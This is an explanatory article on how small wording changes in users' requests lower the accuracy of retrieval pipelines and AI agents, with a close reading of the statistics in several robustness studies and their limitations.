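# How Small Changes in the Wording of Requests Degrade AI Agents

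## What is being tested when only the wording changes

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that carries out a request over several steps by calling tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a code editor. People write these requests in ordinary language, so they can word the same request in many ways. Researchers have begun to keep the task fixed, change only the wording of the request, and measure whether the agent, or the search system it relies on, does worse.

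Suppose someone wants an email assistant to pass on a message. They might type any of these:

- **Plain:** Forward Dana's email about the March invoice to the accounts team.
- **Casual:** hey can u fwd dana's email abt the march invoice to the accounts team, thx
- **Formal:** Could you please forward Dana's email regarding the March invoice to the accounts team?
- **Indirect:** It would help if the accounts team had Dana's email about the March invoice.
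- **Ungrammatical:** Dana email about March invoice, to accounts team you forward it.

All five versions name the same sender, subject and recipient, and the sensible response to each puts the same message in the same inbox. A human secretary would be expected to act on the indirect version as well as the plain one. People choose their wording out of habit or mood, or because English is their second language, and none of these reasons changes what they want done with the invoice. Someone who gets worse service because of their phrasing also can't easily find out, since they normally ask only once.

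### Agents and the search behind them

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a run of an agent as a loop. At step $k$, the model receives a context $C_k$, which holds everything so far. It produces a response $G_k$, which may contain reasoning, text and tool calls, and the environment sends back a result $R_k$, such as the output of a search. The whole run is one sequence that starts with the first context, $C_1$, and grows by a response and a result at every step.

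The user's request is part of $C_1$, so in agents that never trim their context, such as those Bjarnason and colleagues studied, its exact wording is part of the input to every later action. Early differences also compound. When the researchers ran the same coding agent several times on the same task with identical wording, the runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text and went on to different solution strategies.

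Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a simpler arrangement that many agents contain. A program first indexes a collection of documents. When a question arrives, a component called the retriever scores the documents against it and returns the top $k$, often five. The model receives the question and those documents and writes an answer from them. A change in wording can make the retriever miss the right document, or make the model misinterpret the question even when it has the right document. To distinguish these failures, researchers report Recall@k, which in its standard form is the share of the collection's relevant documents that appear in the top $k$. If only one document holds the answer, Recall@5 for a single question is either 1 or 0.

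How much wording affects a retriever depends on how the retriever scores documents. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev and Spitz, 2026) describes the main families of retrievers. A lexical retriever, of which BM25 is the standard example, scores a document by the words it shares with the query. It weights those words using statistics of the collection, so a match on a rare word counts for more than a match on "the". If the email says "bill" and the user types "invoice", "invoice" adds nothing to the score.

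A dense retriever uses a language model to turn the query into a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}_q$ and the document into another, $\mathbf{h}_d$, and scores the pair by how similar the two lists are:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = g(\mathbf{h}_q, \mathbf{h}_d)$$

where $g$ is often the cosine of the angle between them. "Bill" and "invoice" can now land close together. The price is that nobody can split the score into a contribution from each word, so a polite opening or a misspelling shifts the whole list of numbers by an amount that is hard to predict.

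Learned-sparse retrievers such as SPLADE fall in between. *Latent Terms* (2026) explains that they keep the word-by-word index of a lexical system but use a language model to set the weights and add related terms that the text does not contain. An email about a bill may therefore get some weight for "invoice".

Lexical retrievers are more fragile than dense ones when a user picks different words. In *DocRetriever* (2026), a project on searching documents that mix text and images, rephrasing queries reduced the performance of lexical retrievers by about 8% and of dense retrievers by about 4%. Changing the word order had the opposite effect in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), which tested questions with their words shuffled at random. The lexical retriever BM25 scored exactly as before, because it ignores order, while the dense retriever DPR scored significantly lower. Robustness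 to wording therefore depends on both the retriever and the kind of change.

### The dimensions of style

Style here means how someone words a request, as opposed to what they ask for. Most of the definitions below come from *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), which tested RAG pipelines, and *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), which tested email assistants.

| Dimension | What varies | The invoice request, changed |
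|---|---|---|
| Formality | Full sentences and standard punctuation, or slang, shorthand and lower case | can u fwd dana's march invoice email to the accounts team |
| Politeness | How much consideration the wording shows to the reader | Would you be so kind as to forward Dana's email about the March invoice to the accounts team? |
| Readability | How hard the sentence is to read | Transmit the correspondence from Dana regarding the March invoice to the accounting department. |
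| Directness | An explicit question or command, or a hint, wish or stated need | It would help if the accounts team had Dana's email about the March invoice. |
| Verbosity | The request alone, or the request inside chatter that adds no facts | Sorry, my inbox is chaos today. Could you forward Dana's email about the March invoice to the accounts team? Anyway, I need a coffee. |
| Grammaticality | Standard grammar and spelling, or typos, slips and odd word order | Dana email about March invoice, to accounts team you forward it. |

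Readability is the one dimension with a simple formula. Cao and colleagues used the Flesch Reading Ease Score, which falls as sentences and words get longer:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The plain invoice request has 11 words and 17 syllables and scores about 65 for readability. The "transmit the correspondence" version has 13 words and 25 syllables and scores about 31, well under the ceiling of 60 for a less readable rewrite. Classifiers, small models that other researchers had trained to label text, assessed formality and politeness.

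The same label can cover different kinds of errors. Cao and colleagues use "grammatical correctness" for both random typos and sentences that a program translated into Afrikaans and back, while the ungrammatical requests in the email study imitate a learner's English, with rearranged word order. Changing one dimension also tends to change others. The formal version of the invoice request is politer than the plain one, and it turns a command into a question. A finding that "formality" lowers an agent's score by some number of points is therefore about one set of rewrites, and reading those rewrites helps to interpret it.

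Missing information is easy to mistake for style. "Could you send that on to accounts?" is casual, but it also fails to identify the email, so a good assistant ought to ask which one. Indirect rewrites are especially prone to this. In one of their benchmarks, Chen, Dutt and colleagues accepted only 64 of 90 indirect rewrites, mainly because those that did not state the operation directly often left out the record's identifier too. A rewrite can also add a requirement. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) distinguish changing "best CRM" to "top CRM" (a CRM is software for tracking customers) from changing it to "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people", which should get a different answer.

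Dialect also needs its own category. A sentence in Nigerian English or Colloquial Singapore English follows the grammar of a community of speakers, so counting it as faulty would be a linguistic mistake.

In a deliberate attack, the attacker keeps rephrasing a request until the agent fails, which reveals the worst case. The writer of a style variant doesn't see the agent's answers, so the results are closer to what ordinary users would experience.

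### The invariance test

The logic of these experiments comes from software testing. A tester normally needs an oracle, a way of knowing the right output for each input, but many programs have no practical one. Metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys, avoids this problem by checking a relation between the outputs of several runs. For example, replacing a word in a film review with a synonym should leave the sentiment label unchanged, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList testing method, applied this idea to language models as the invariance test. It also included the directional expectation test, in which the tester edits the input so that the output should change in a known way.

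The strictest requirement, from *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), is that for every problem $p$ and every meaning-preserving rewrite $\tau$, the agent's output on $\tau(p)$ should be equivalent to its output on $p$. For agents that take actions, equivalence should not mean similar text, because a casual message may well deserve a casual reply, and two different sequences of clicks can book the same meeting. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore compares end states. It pairs two task descriptions if both should leave the system in the same final state, regardless of what the agent does or writes along the way.

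Agents also behave somewhat randomly, so the comparison has to be between success rates. If $x$ is the original request, $x'$ the variant and $y$ the correct outcome, the test is:

$$\text{if } y(x') = y(x), \text{ then } \Pr[\text{success} \mid x'] = \Pr[\text{success} \mid x]$$

The test is valid only if $x'$ has the same correct outcome as the original request, so someone has to check this. If the check is careless, the experiment measures the effect of changing the task, not just the wording. The test also doesn't measure competence, since an agent that fails every request in every style passes it perfectly.

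### Two signs of surface-level generalisation

Surface-level generalisation is success that depends on wording patterns common in training, so it fails when the wording changes but the task does not. A model that has learned such patterns should sometimes change its output when the meaning is the same, which Niu and Bansal (2018) called over-sensitivity, and sometimes keep the same output when the meaning has changed, which they called over-stability. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* introduced a set of edits to test for each. The edits for over-sensitivity include paraphrases and grammar errors, which should not change the response. The edits for over-stability include turning "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee", which should change it.

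One of Niu and Bansal's models, trained on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, showed both faults. They scored its replies by how well the technical verbs matched those in a reference reply. The score was 5.94 out of 100 on the original messages (these were weak models) and fell to 4.25 when another model paraphrased them. When they negated the main verb, which should have made the reference reply wrong, the score was 6.06. When they swapped in antonyms, such as "uninstall" for "install", it was 5.85. Neither score differed significantly from the original score.

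Another of their models, DynoNet, shows why the invariance test is not enough on its own, since a model can pass it by ignoring most of the wording. DynoNet chatted with a copy of itself to find an item that both had on their lists. Paraphrases, dropped words and grammar errors did not hurt its performance, but neither did negation, which changes the meaning of a message. After further tests with random words, Niu and Bansal concluded that DynoNet paid attention only to the names of items in the messages.

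Much stronger models have since shown over-stability. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models of mid-2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, fifty programming exercises from the website LeetCode with a pivotal word flipped, such as "max" to "min". They ran the resulting code against the original exercise's tests, so a pass meant the model had solved the old problem. Only 54% of the programs failed those tests and so counted as having adapted.

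That figure could be too high or too low. It counts broken programs as adapted, and the models failed around 8 to 15% of the exercises before any edit. But the function the models had to complete also kept its descriptive name. The name contradicted the rest of the instructions, so the models had some reason to follow it. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral placeholder, the median pass rate on the old tests dropped from 46% to 34%. The name therefore explains part of the effect, but about a third of the programs still solved the original problem instead of the one set. All six models are now several generations old.

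A drop in performance after rewording may have an innocent explanation, such as a lexical retriever built only to match words. A model that overlooks a word that reverses the request's meaning may likewise be treating it as a typo. Finding both problems in the same system is much harder to explain away, so it is useful that *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* includes one edit that changes the meaning alongside seven that preserve it.

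### Measuring the change

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks with the original wording and 72% with a variant. Its score has fallen by 8 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms. A fall from 20% to 12% is also 8 points, but it is 40% in relative terms, because the starting score was lower. Cao and colleagues report relative drops and the email study reports percentage points, so their headline numbers aren't comparable without conversion.

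An average can also hide what happened. Take 100 tasks with these invented results:

| | Variant succeeds | Variant fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original succeeds** | 70 | 10 |
| **Original fails** | 10 | 10 |

Both wordings score 80%, but changing the wording broke 10 tasks and repaired 10 others. The equal scores don't help the 10 users whose tasks broke. Repairs are to be expected because the original wording is only one of many equivalent phrasings, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, and is usually the one the benchmark's author happened to write.

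Hence the paired comparison, which follows each task from one wording to the other. The exact McNemar test looks only at tasks that switched. If wording gave no advantage either way, each switch would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like a coin toss. With $b$ broken and $c$ repaired, the probability of a split at least this lopsided is:

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

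If the new wording breaks 15 tasks and repairs 5, the score falls from 80% to 70% and $p$ is about 0.04, which most researchers would accept as a real drop. If it breaks 10 and repairs 10, the test finds no effect even though 20 tasks switched, because it detects only a net loss.

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of hidden switching. It tested three models on 150 tool-calling tasks, making four trivial changes to the requests, such as collapsing spaces or adding a generic instruction. Each model's average stayed within about 2 points, but individual tasks did switch, in no more than about 4% of comparisons between two wordings. The paper's main claim is that rewording varies results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning does. That ratio is inflated because it compares the spread of single-task results with the spread of 150-task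 averages, which always vary less. A per-task calculation from the paper's figures gives a ratio of about 4.5 for the smallest model, under 2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and roughly 1 for the larger Llama model, where rewording varied results no more than rerunning did.

Rerunning matters because an agent given the identical request twice may succeed once and fail once. Setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to zero does not eliminate this variation, because rounding in the hardware and changes in the environment remain. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, 12.1 to 14.3% of task outcomes changed when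 one condition was rerun unchanged, even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Outcomes varied much less on the tool-calling tasks above, where at most 2.7% of tasks had different outcomes across ten runs.

Because the noise varies so much, each experiment needs its own baseline. In the earlier example, 10 tasks broke and 10 were repaired when the wording changed. If rerunning the original wording also breaks 8 tasks and repairs 8, wording accounts for perhaps 4 of the 20 switches. If rerunning breaks only one and repairs only one, wording accounts for nearly all of them. Many benchmarks report a single run per condition, which is not enough to distinguish these cases.

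Jack and colleagues, who work at a company called Unusual, compared the effect of rewording a prompt with the variation between runs of the same prompt. They asked assistants with web search to recommend products and measured overlap, the share of all brands on either of two lists that appeared on both. When the identical prompt was run twice, the overlap was just 0.50 to 0.61, so a good part of the instability occurred without any change in wording. Cosmetic rewordings reduced the overlap to 0.29, which puts the effect of wording itself between 0.21 and 0.32.

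## Question answering with retrieved documents

When a question has one known answer, researchers can score the search and answer stages of a RAG pipeline separately, so they can easily see which stage a change in wording degrades.

Retrieval specialists were already testing the retrieval stage on its own in the early 2020s. Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) studied how typos in queries affect retrievers built on BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so one wrong letter can turn a familiar word into a string of odd fragments. Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2022) ran retrieval pipelines on generated paraphrases and other variants of queries, and Wu and colleagues (2022) studied word substitutions.

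*Out of Style*, which Cao and colleagues released in April 2025 and published in its final form in March 2026, measured the effect on the final answer as well as on retrieval. A few months after the first release, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, also tested each component both alone and within the full pipeline. In more than 1,092 experiments on general and specialised questions, Perçin and colleagues found that even minor changes to a query can significantly degrade commonly used retrievers. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested adaptive RAG, in which the system decides case by case whether to search. *Out of Style* gives the most detailed breakdown by style, though its tables support some conclusions that differ from those in its text.

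### How the questions changed

Cao and colleagues used four collections of questions. PopQA and EntityQuestions contain short, regular questions about named people, places and works, such as where someone was born. MS MARCO and Natural Questions contain searches that people typed into Bing and Google, often in lower case and without a question mark.

Each kind of change was applied to 5,000 questions from each collection. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the questions to be less formal, less readable or more polite. Three different prompts for each of these changes gave 15,000 rewrites per change in each collection. Simple programs made the two kinds of "grammatical" change.

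| Change | Method | Requirement | Example of a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less formal | GPT-4o-mini | A classifier puts the probability of "formal" below 0.5 | Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious! |
| Less readable | GPT-4o-mini | Flesch score below 60 | What genre of musical compositions is performed by Anbe Sivam? |
| More polite | GPT-4o-mini | A classifier puts "polite" and "somewhat polite" above 0.5 together | May I kindly inquire which music label represents Time in Place? |
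| Typos | Letters added, deleted or swapped for others at random, with a 20% chance per word | At least one edit | What is Rembrandt faumous for? |
| Round-trip translation | English to Afrikaans and back | The result differs from the original | Where is Flemington Racecourse? |

The last example, which came from a question that ended with the word "located", is good English. Round-trip translation therefore sometimes produces an ordinary paraphrase and sometimes a broken sentence. The informal example is also complicated, because it adds chatter as well as slang.

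To guard against changes of meaning, Cao and colleagues kept a rewrite only if a sentence-comparison model scored its similarity to the original above 0.7. Two people then checked a sample. The main text reports 100 questions and a 97.33% rate of preserved meaning, while the appendix describes 250 questions, with rates from 86.7% (typos in Natural Questions) to 100%. The sample was small by either account, and it came only from EntityQuestions and Natural Questions, while retrieval worsened most on the other two collections.

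Baselines differ between most sets of rewrites because the sets start from different questions. The 5,000 questions rewritten for formality, for example, differ from the 5,000 rewritten for readability. Some sets are easier than others even before rewriting. With one retriever, Recall@5 on unchanged PopQA questions ranges from 0.59 to 0.70 across sets. Only the typo and translation conditions start from identical questions, so their results are the most directly comparable.

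### Evidence that slides down the ranking

Both retrievers in the study are dense. Contriever, the older one, learned from raw text without labelled examples. ModernBERT Embed is a newer model with a more varied training mixture. Cao and colleagues define Recall@$k$ as the fraction of retrieved documents that contain a correct answer, but their scores climb steadily with $k$, to almost 0.9 at $k = 100$, and a fraction of documents would hardly do that. The numbers make sense as a share of questions:

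$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{\text{questions with an answer in at least one of the top } k \text{ passages}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Averaged over the four collections, Recall@5 fell by these relative amounts:

| Change | Contriever | ModernBERT Embed | Largest single drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 22% | 15% | 31% (Natural Questions, Contriever) |
| Less formal | 22% | 12% | 40% (MS MARCO, Contriever) |
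| Round-trip translation | 19% | 20% | 30% (PopQA, ModernBERT) |
| Less readable | 14% | 14% | 21% (MS MARCO, Contriever) |
| More polite | 7% | 6% | 16% (MS MARCO, Contriever) |

With 5,000 questions per set, chance should move an average by at most about one point, so nearly all of these drops are real. The paper's headline figure, a 40.41% relative fall for informal MS MARCO questions, is much less typical. Contriever found an answer for 25% of those questions before the rewrite and 15% after. ModernBERT fell from 41% to 34% on the same collection. Without MS MARCO, Contriever's average drop for informal wording is 15%.

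MS MARCO may be a special case because its questions are typically search queries, such as "how long can chicken stay good in the fridge", which aren't formal to begin with. Making them "less formal" mostly means adding conversational words, and the informal rewrites were on average nearly 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the originals. Cao and colleagues argue that the added length doesn't cause the drop in performance, because round-trip translation barely changes length and still lowers performance a great deal. But translation could lower performance for a separate reason. The polite rewrites are better evidence for their view, because they added 7 tokens and lowered performance only a little, while the less readable ones added 5 and lowered it about twice as much. The kind of words added evidently matters, though the study can't separate the effect of slang from that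 of padding.

The ranking of the styles also changed when a different model did the rewriting. Cao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 500 PopQA questions with Llama 3.1 70B as the rewriter. Recall@5 fell by 14% (10 percentage points) for polite questions and 10% (8 points) for informal ones, whereas with GPT-4o-mini the informal questions had the larger drop. With only 500 questions, the difference between the two losses could be chance, but the reversal is still a reason not to read much into small gaps between styles.

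Recall@5 can drop even when the right passage is still retrieved, because rewording the question shifts every passage's score a little. Suppose the right passage was third and nine others move ahead of it, leaving it twelfth. Recall@5 for that question falls from 1 to 0, while Recall@100 stays at 1. The model receives only the top five passages, so ranking the right one twelfth has the same effect as not retrieving it at all.

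Typos reduce recall less when more passages are retrieved. On Natural Questions, they lowered Contriever's Recall@5 by 19 percentage points, from 62% to 43%, but its Recall@100 by only 11, from 88% to 77%. Across all four collections, Contriever's relative drop from typos shrinks from 22% at five passages to 12% at a hundred. ModernBERT's shrinks from about 15% to about 6%, according to the paper's tables. The paper's text instead gives 20.1% and 9.8%, which are the figures for round-trip translation.

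The informal MS MARCO questions fit this pattern less well. Contriever lost 10 points with five passages and 12 with a hundred. The relative drop fell from 41% to 22%, but only because the baseline more than doubled as the list got longer. The informal wording moved evidence down the ranking at every depth, and for many questions the evidence fell below hundredth place.

### When a correct answer counts as correct

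In the second stage, nine models answered each question from the top five passages: three Gemma 2 models from Google, two Llama 3.1 models from Meta and four Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba. They have between 2 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. All nine date from 2024 and are several generations old. Each prompt also included two solved examples, one in plain wording and one in the style under test. The second example showed the models the style in advance, which users of a real system can't usually arrange.

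The main score is answer match, which counts a reply as correct if a reference answer appears anywhere in it. Exact match requires the whole reply to equal the reference. If the reference is "rock music", then "It is rock music" passes the first test and fails the second. A third score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (the share of the reply's words that are in the reference) and recall $R$ (the share of the reference's words that are in the reply):

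$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Over all conditions, Cao and colleagues report average falls of 16.52% in answer match, 19.60% in F1 and 41.15% in exact match. Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model in the study, illustrates how much depends on the choice. These are its relative drops when the questions became informal, with ModernBERT as the retriever:

| Collection | Answer match | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
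| PopQA | 11% | 37% | 59% |
| EntityQuestions | 6% | 32% | 49% |
| Natural Questions | 9% | 30% | 51% |
| MS MARCO | 21% | 17% | 49% |

On PopQA its exact-match score fell from 49% to 20%, while answer match fell only from 66% to 59%. Most of the exact-match drop therefore came from replies that still contained the right answer, but in a longer sentence. Cao and colleagues read replies to the polite questions and found that the models tended to answer more fully and formally. The prompt added to the problem because its instruction was to answer in one sentence, but its solved examples were bare phrases like "rock music". Exact match counts only the bare phrase as correct, so a model that follows the written instruction is marked wrong.

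The 41.15% average also counts improvements as losses, because the exact-match tables give the size of each change but not its direction. Gemma 2 27B, for example, scored 0.44% on one set of plain questions and 1.22% on the informal versions, but the table lists this improvement as 177.27%, alongside the losses.

Answer match is the more sensible measure, but it can also err. If the reference is "1 to 2 days" and a chatty question gets the reply "a day or two", the reply scores zero. This may partly explain why MS MARCO, where references are often longer than a name, shows the largest answer-match drop for informal questions.

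With ModernBERT as the retriever, answer match fell by an average of 28% across models and collections for round-trip translation, 16% for less readable questions, 13% for typos, 12% for informal questions and 7% for polite ones. The abstract mentions a drop of up to 38.86% for grammatical errors, but the largest reliable entry in the tables for the basic pipeline is 35.3%, for Llama 3.1 70B on translated PopQA questions. Contriever's answer-match results for polite EntityQuestions also seem to have been copied by mistake from its results for informal ones, since the two columns are identical to the last digit for all nine models. They show a drop of about 9%, although politeness reduced Contriever's recall on that collection by less than 2%. ModernBERT's 4% drop on the same polite questions is more believable.

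### How a search error becomes a wrong answer

Cao and colleagues also put the PopQA questions to the models without any retrieved passages. They report that rewording lowered answer match by an average of 10.78% without retrieval and 22.53% with it. The second figure is probably too high. The PopQA entries in their tables give an average of about 19.5% across both retrievers, all nine models and all five changes, which is still nearly double the drop without retrieval.

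The results on informal questions are the clearest evidence that the search step, rather than the language model, had trouble with the wording. Without retrieval, the models answered questions such as "Yo, do you know who wrote Intensity?" about as well as they answered the original versions. With retrieval, answer match on informal questions fell by 12% when ModernBERT retrieved the documents and by 17% when Contriever did.

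Users may still be better off with retrieval, even when rewording hurts it more. If rewording cuts a pipeline's accuracy from 50% to 40% and that of a model alone from 20% to 18%, the pipeline has lost twice as much in relative terms but still answers more than twice as many questions correctly. PopQA also includes many obscure subjects, and rewording can't lower a model's accuracy on questions it could never answer.

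The passage of errors from one stage to the next can be written down. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the evidence is in the top five, $a$ the model's accuracy when the evidence is there, and $b$ its accuracy when it is missing. The overall accuracy is

$$A = r\,a + (1 - r)\,b$$

If rewording lowers $r$ to $r'$ and leaves $a$ and $b$ alone, accuracy falls by $(r - r')(a - b)$. Each lost passage costs the difference between answering with the evidence and answering without it. Note that $b$ can be lower than the accuracy of the same model with no passages at all. The prompt here tells the model to use the retrieved context, so five passages about the wrong thing may talk it out of an answer it knew. Dividing by the original accuracy gives a useful limit:

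$$\frac{A - A'}{A} = \frac{(r - r')(a - b)}{r\,a + (1 - r)\,b} \;\le\; \frac{r - r'}{r}$$

If rewording harms only the search, the relative drop in correct answers can't exceed the relative drop in recall, assuming the questions that lose their evidence are otherwise typical of those that had it. A larger drop in correct answers means that rewording also hurt the model's own reading of the question.

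Typos and round-trip translation start from the same questions, so they make a fair test. These are the relative drops with ModernBERT, the answer figures being averages over the nine models:

| Collection | Typos: Recall@5 | Typos: answer match | Translation: Recall@5 | Translation: answer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 22% | 21% | 30% | 34% |
| EntityQuestions | 11% | 12% | 15% | 22% |
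| Natural Questions | 13% | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| MS MARCO | 12% | 8% | 18% | 28% |

Worse search results can account for nearly all of the drop in answer quality caused by typos. They can't account for the whole drop caused by round-trip translation on any of the four collections, and on MS MARCO they leave 10 percentage points unexplained. Something in the translated questions also misleads the model after the search.

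### The trouble with HMS Blankney

Cao and colleagues attribute the effect of translation to changes in sentence structure, and conclude that RAG systems are more vulnerable to these than to superficial mistakes. Their own examples suggest a simpler cause, which is that translation alters names. A question about which company produced the British warship HMS Blankney became a question about HMS Blankey after translation into Afrikaans and back. In one of the solved examples in the prompts, Michael Jack became Michael Jacques. The name of a band, The Eruption of Mount St. Helens!, lost its capital letters and now reads as a reference to the volcanic event.

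A question about a named thing relies almost entirely on the name to identify it. "HMS Blankney" identifies one ship, while "Which company produced" could apply to thousands of objects. If translation changes the name, the retriever searches for a different ship. The model receives the same wrong name, so even a correct passage about the Blankney may not seem to answer the question. This would explain why translation harms the answers more than the search results alone would predict.

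The safeguards were weak against this kind of error. A sentence with one altered name shares nearly all its words with the original, so it can easily pass a similarity threshold of 0.7. Human checkers were told to reject a typo or a translation only if it changed more than two characters in a name. Blankney and Blankey differ by one character, so that rewrite counts as preserving the meaning.

The error on "Blankey" is arguably a failure of the system, since people do misspell names and a search system ought to tolerate it, as a librarian would by guessing the right ship. But Michael Jacques is a different person from Michael Jack, so a system that answers with Michael Jack's birthplace has made a mistake. The invariance test doesn't apply when the correct answer has changed. Nobody has counted how many of the translated questions are of each kind, so the 28% average for translation is an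 upper limit on the effect of clumsy grammar, and the actual effect is quite possibly much smaller.

Typos sometimes alter names too, and GPT-4o-mini changed one when it made a question about Michael Jack less readable, so that it asked about Michael Jackson. The published examples of informal and polite rewrites keep their names intact, so these rewrites are a better measure of the effect of style. With the stronger retriever, the system loses around 12% of its correct answers when questions are informal and 7% when they are polite. These losses are much smaller than the headline figures, but they still put people who write that way at a disadvantage.

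### Bigger models, HyDE and reranking

Larger answering models made better use of the retrieved passages when PopQA questions were less readable. The relative drop for the Qwen models shrank from 22% at 3 billion parameters to 16% at 72 billion. With round-trip translation, the drop for Qwen barely changed with size on PopQA (32.9% to 33.7%) and narrowed by about 5 to 6 points on the other three collections. These results give little support to Cao and colleagues' claim that the gap widens with size, which they suggest happens because larger models attempt more precise reasoning and so have more trouble with the altered structure. But no answering model, whatever its size, can use a passage that the retriever fails to find.

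The other two remedies change the search. Query expansion with HyDE (short for hypothetical document embeddings) first asks a language model to write a passage that might answer the question. The retriever then searches for real passages that resemble the invented one. The invented passage may contain factual errors, but it supplies the right vocabulary and kind of prose for the search, and it should be much the same whether the user wrote "Yo" or "May I kindly inquire".

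Reranking re-sorts the results of the first search without changing the search itself. A retriever encodes questions and passages separately, which is fast enough for millions of documents but never compares the two texts directly. A cross-encoder reads the question and one passage together and scores the pair. This is more accurate but slower, so it runs only on a short list. In this study Recall@100 is the same before and after reranking, so the short list must have been the top 100. Reranking can therefore move a passage from twelfth place to second, but it cannot promote one ranked 150th.

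For Contriever on PopQA, the relative drops in Recall@5 were:

| Change | Basic search | With HyDE | With reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 28% | 7% | 18% |
| Less formal | 20% | 6% | 10% |
| Less readable | 18% | 8% | 15% |
| More polite | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| Round-trip translation | 29% | 31% | 26% |

With Contriever, HyDE removed more than half of the drop in every row except translation. For informal MS MARCO questions, the drop shrank from about 41% to 11%. Cao and colleagues conclude that pipelines with these additions remain similarly vulnerable to rewording, which is too pessimistic for this combination. The translation exception also fits the explanation that translation damages names. A language model can understand slang and often repair a misspelt word, but if translation has changed a name to "Michael Jacques", the model will write a passage about the wrong person.

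HyDE helped ModernBERT, the better retriever, less. On PopQA, it raised ModernBERT's Recall@5 by 5 points for questions with typos and by about 1 point for informal, polite and less readable ones. But it lowered Recall@5 by 3 to 4 points for questions in their original wording and by nearly 7 for translated ones. The gap between original and reworded questions therefore shrank partly because retrieval got worse for the originals, which the size of the gap alone doesn't show.

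Reranking had no such drawback on PopQA, where it helped plain questions and helped reworded ones more. With ModernBERT, the gap between formal and informal questions fell from 10 points to under 4. On MS MARCO, whose results the main text doesn't discuss, reranking widened the gaps. It raised Recall@5 for plain questions from 41% to 45% but left the informal versions at about 34 to 35%. For less readable questions, it lowered recall from 34% to 33% while raising recall for the originals from 40% to 44%, so the gap roughly doubled from 6 points to 11.

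The rerankers in the study were cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO, so they learned relevance from that collection's queries, which are short search-box strings. The original MS MARCO questions match that style, but the rewrites depart from it. A reranker that had partly learned the style, and not just what makes a passage relevant, would produce this result. Running the same test with a reranker trained on conversational questions would show whether that is the reason.

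## Search agents that write their own queries

In a single-pass pipeline, the retriever searches with the user's own words. In a search agent, a language model reads the request, writes a query, reads the results, and then either answers or writes another query. A typo or slang in the request reaches the retriever only if the model copies it, but the model's own wording now affects every search. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval by agents, warns of semantic drift, in which successive queries gradually move away from what the user wanted to know.

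### One question, searched once and searched in a loop

Suppose someone types "yo wats the capitol of the country the guy who wrote Thigns Fall Apart is from". *Things Fall Apart* is a novel by Chinua Achebe, who was Nigerian, so the answer is Abuja.

A single-pass pipeline with a lexical retriever searches for those words exactly as written. "Thigns" matches nothing, "capitol" matches pages about legislative buildings, and "fall apart" matches song lyrics. If the top five passages mention neither Achebe nor Abuja, the model has to answer from memory. Correct spelling would help only partly, because the question doesn't mention Nigeria.

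In a loop, the model probably recognises the title and searches for "Things Fall Apart author". The results name Achebe and his country. The model then searches for "capital of Nigeria" and finds Abuja. The second query contains none of the user's spelling.

But if the model first searches for "Fall Apart writer", it may find a song, look up the songwriter's country and report that country's capital. That answer would be wrong, even though each step follows sensibly from the one before.

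### How agents word and repeat their searches

Agents' queries contain fewer spelling mistakes than people's. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, logged the searches of small open agents (3 and 7 billion parameters) as they answered questions from three public collections. A spellchecker found errors in about 16% of the original questions and 5% of the agents' queries. The agents also used 25 to 50% fewer question words such as "who" and "how". This fits the idea that a model filters out some of the user's style, but Pezzuti and colleagues didn't check whether the agents had corrected the misspelt words or just dropped them, or whether cleaner queries led to better answers. The filtering also happens only when the agent searches, and one of the 3-billion-parameter agents made fewer than 300 searches for 7,405 questions.

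In the first few steps, the agents added or removed words from their queries. After that, they tended to alternate between substantially new queries and exact copies of earlier ones. Pezzuti and colleagues suggest that the agents repeat queries when other strategies fail. On a fixed collection, an identical query returns the same documents, so repeating it can't make up for poor early searches.

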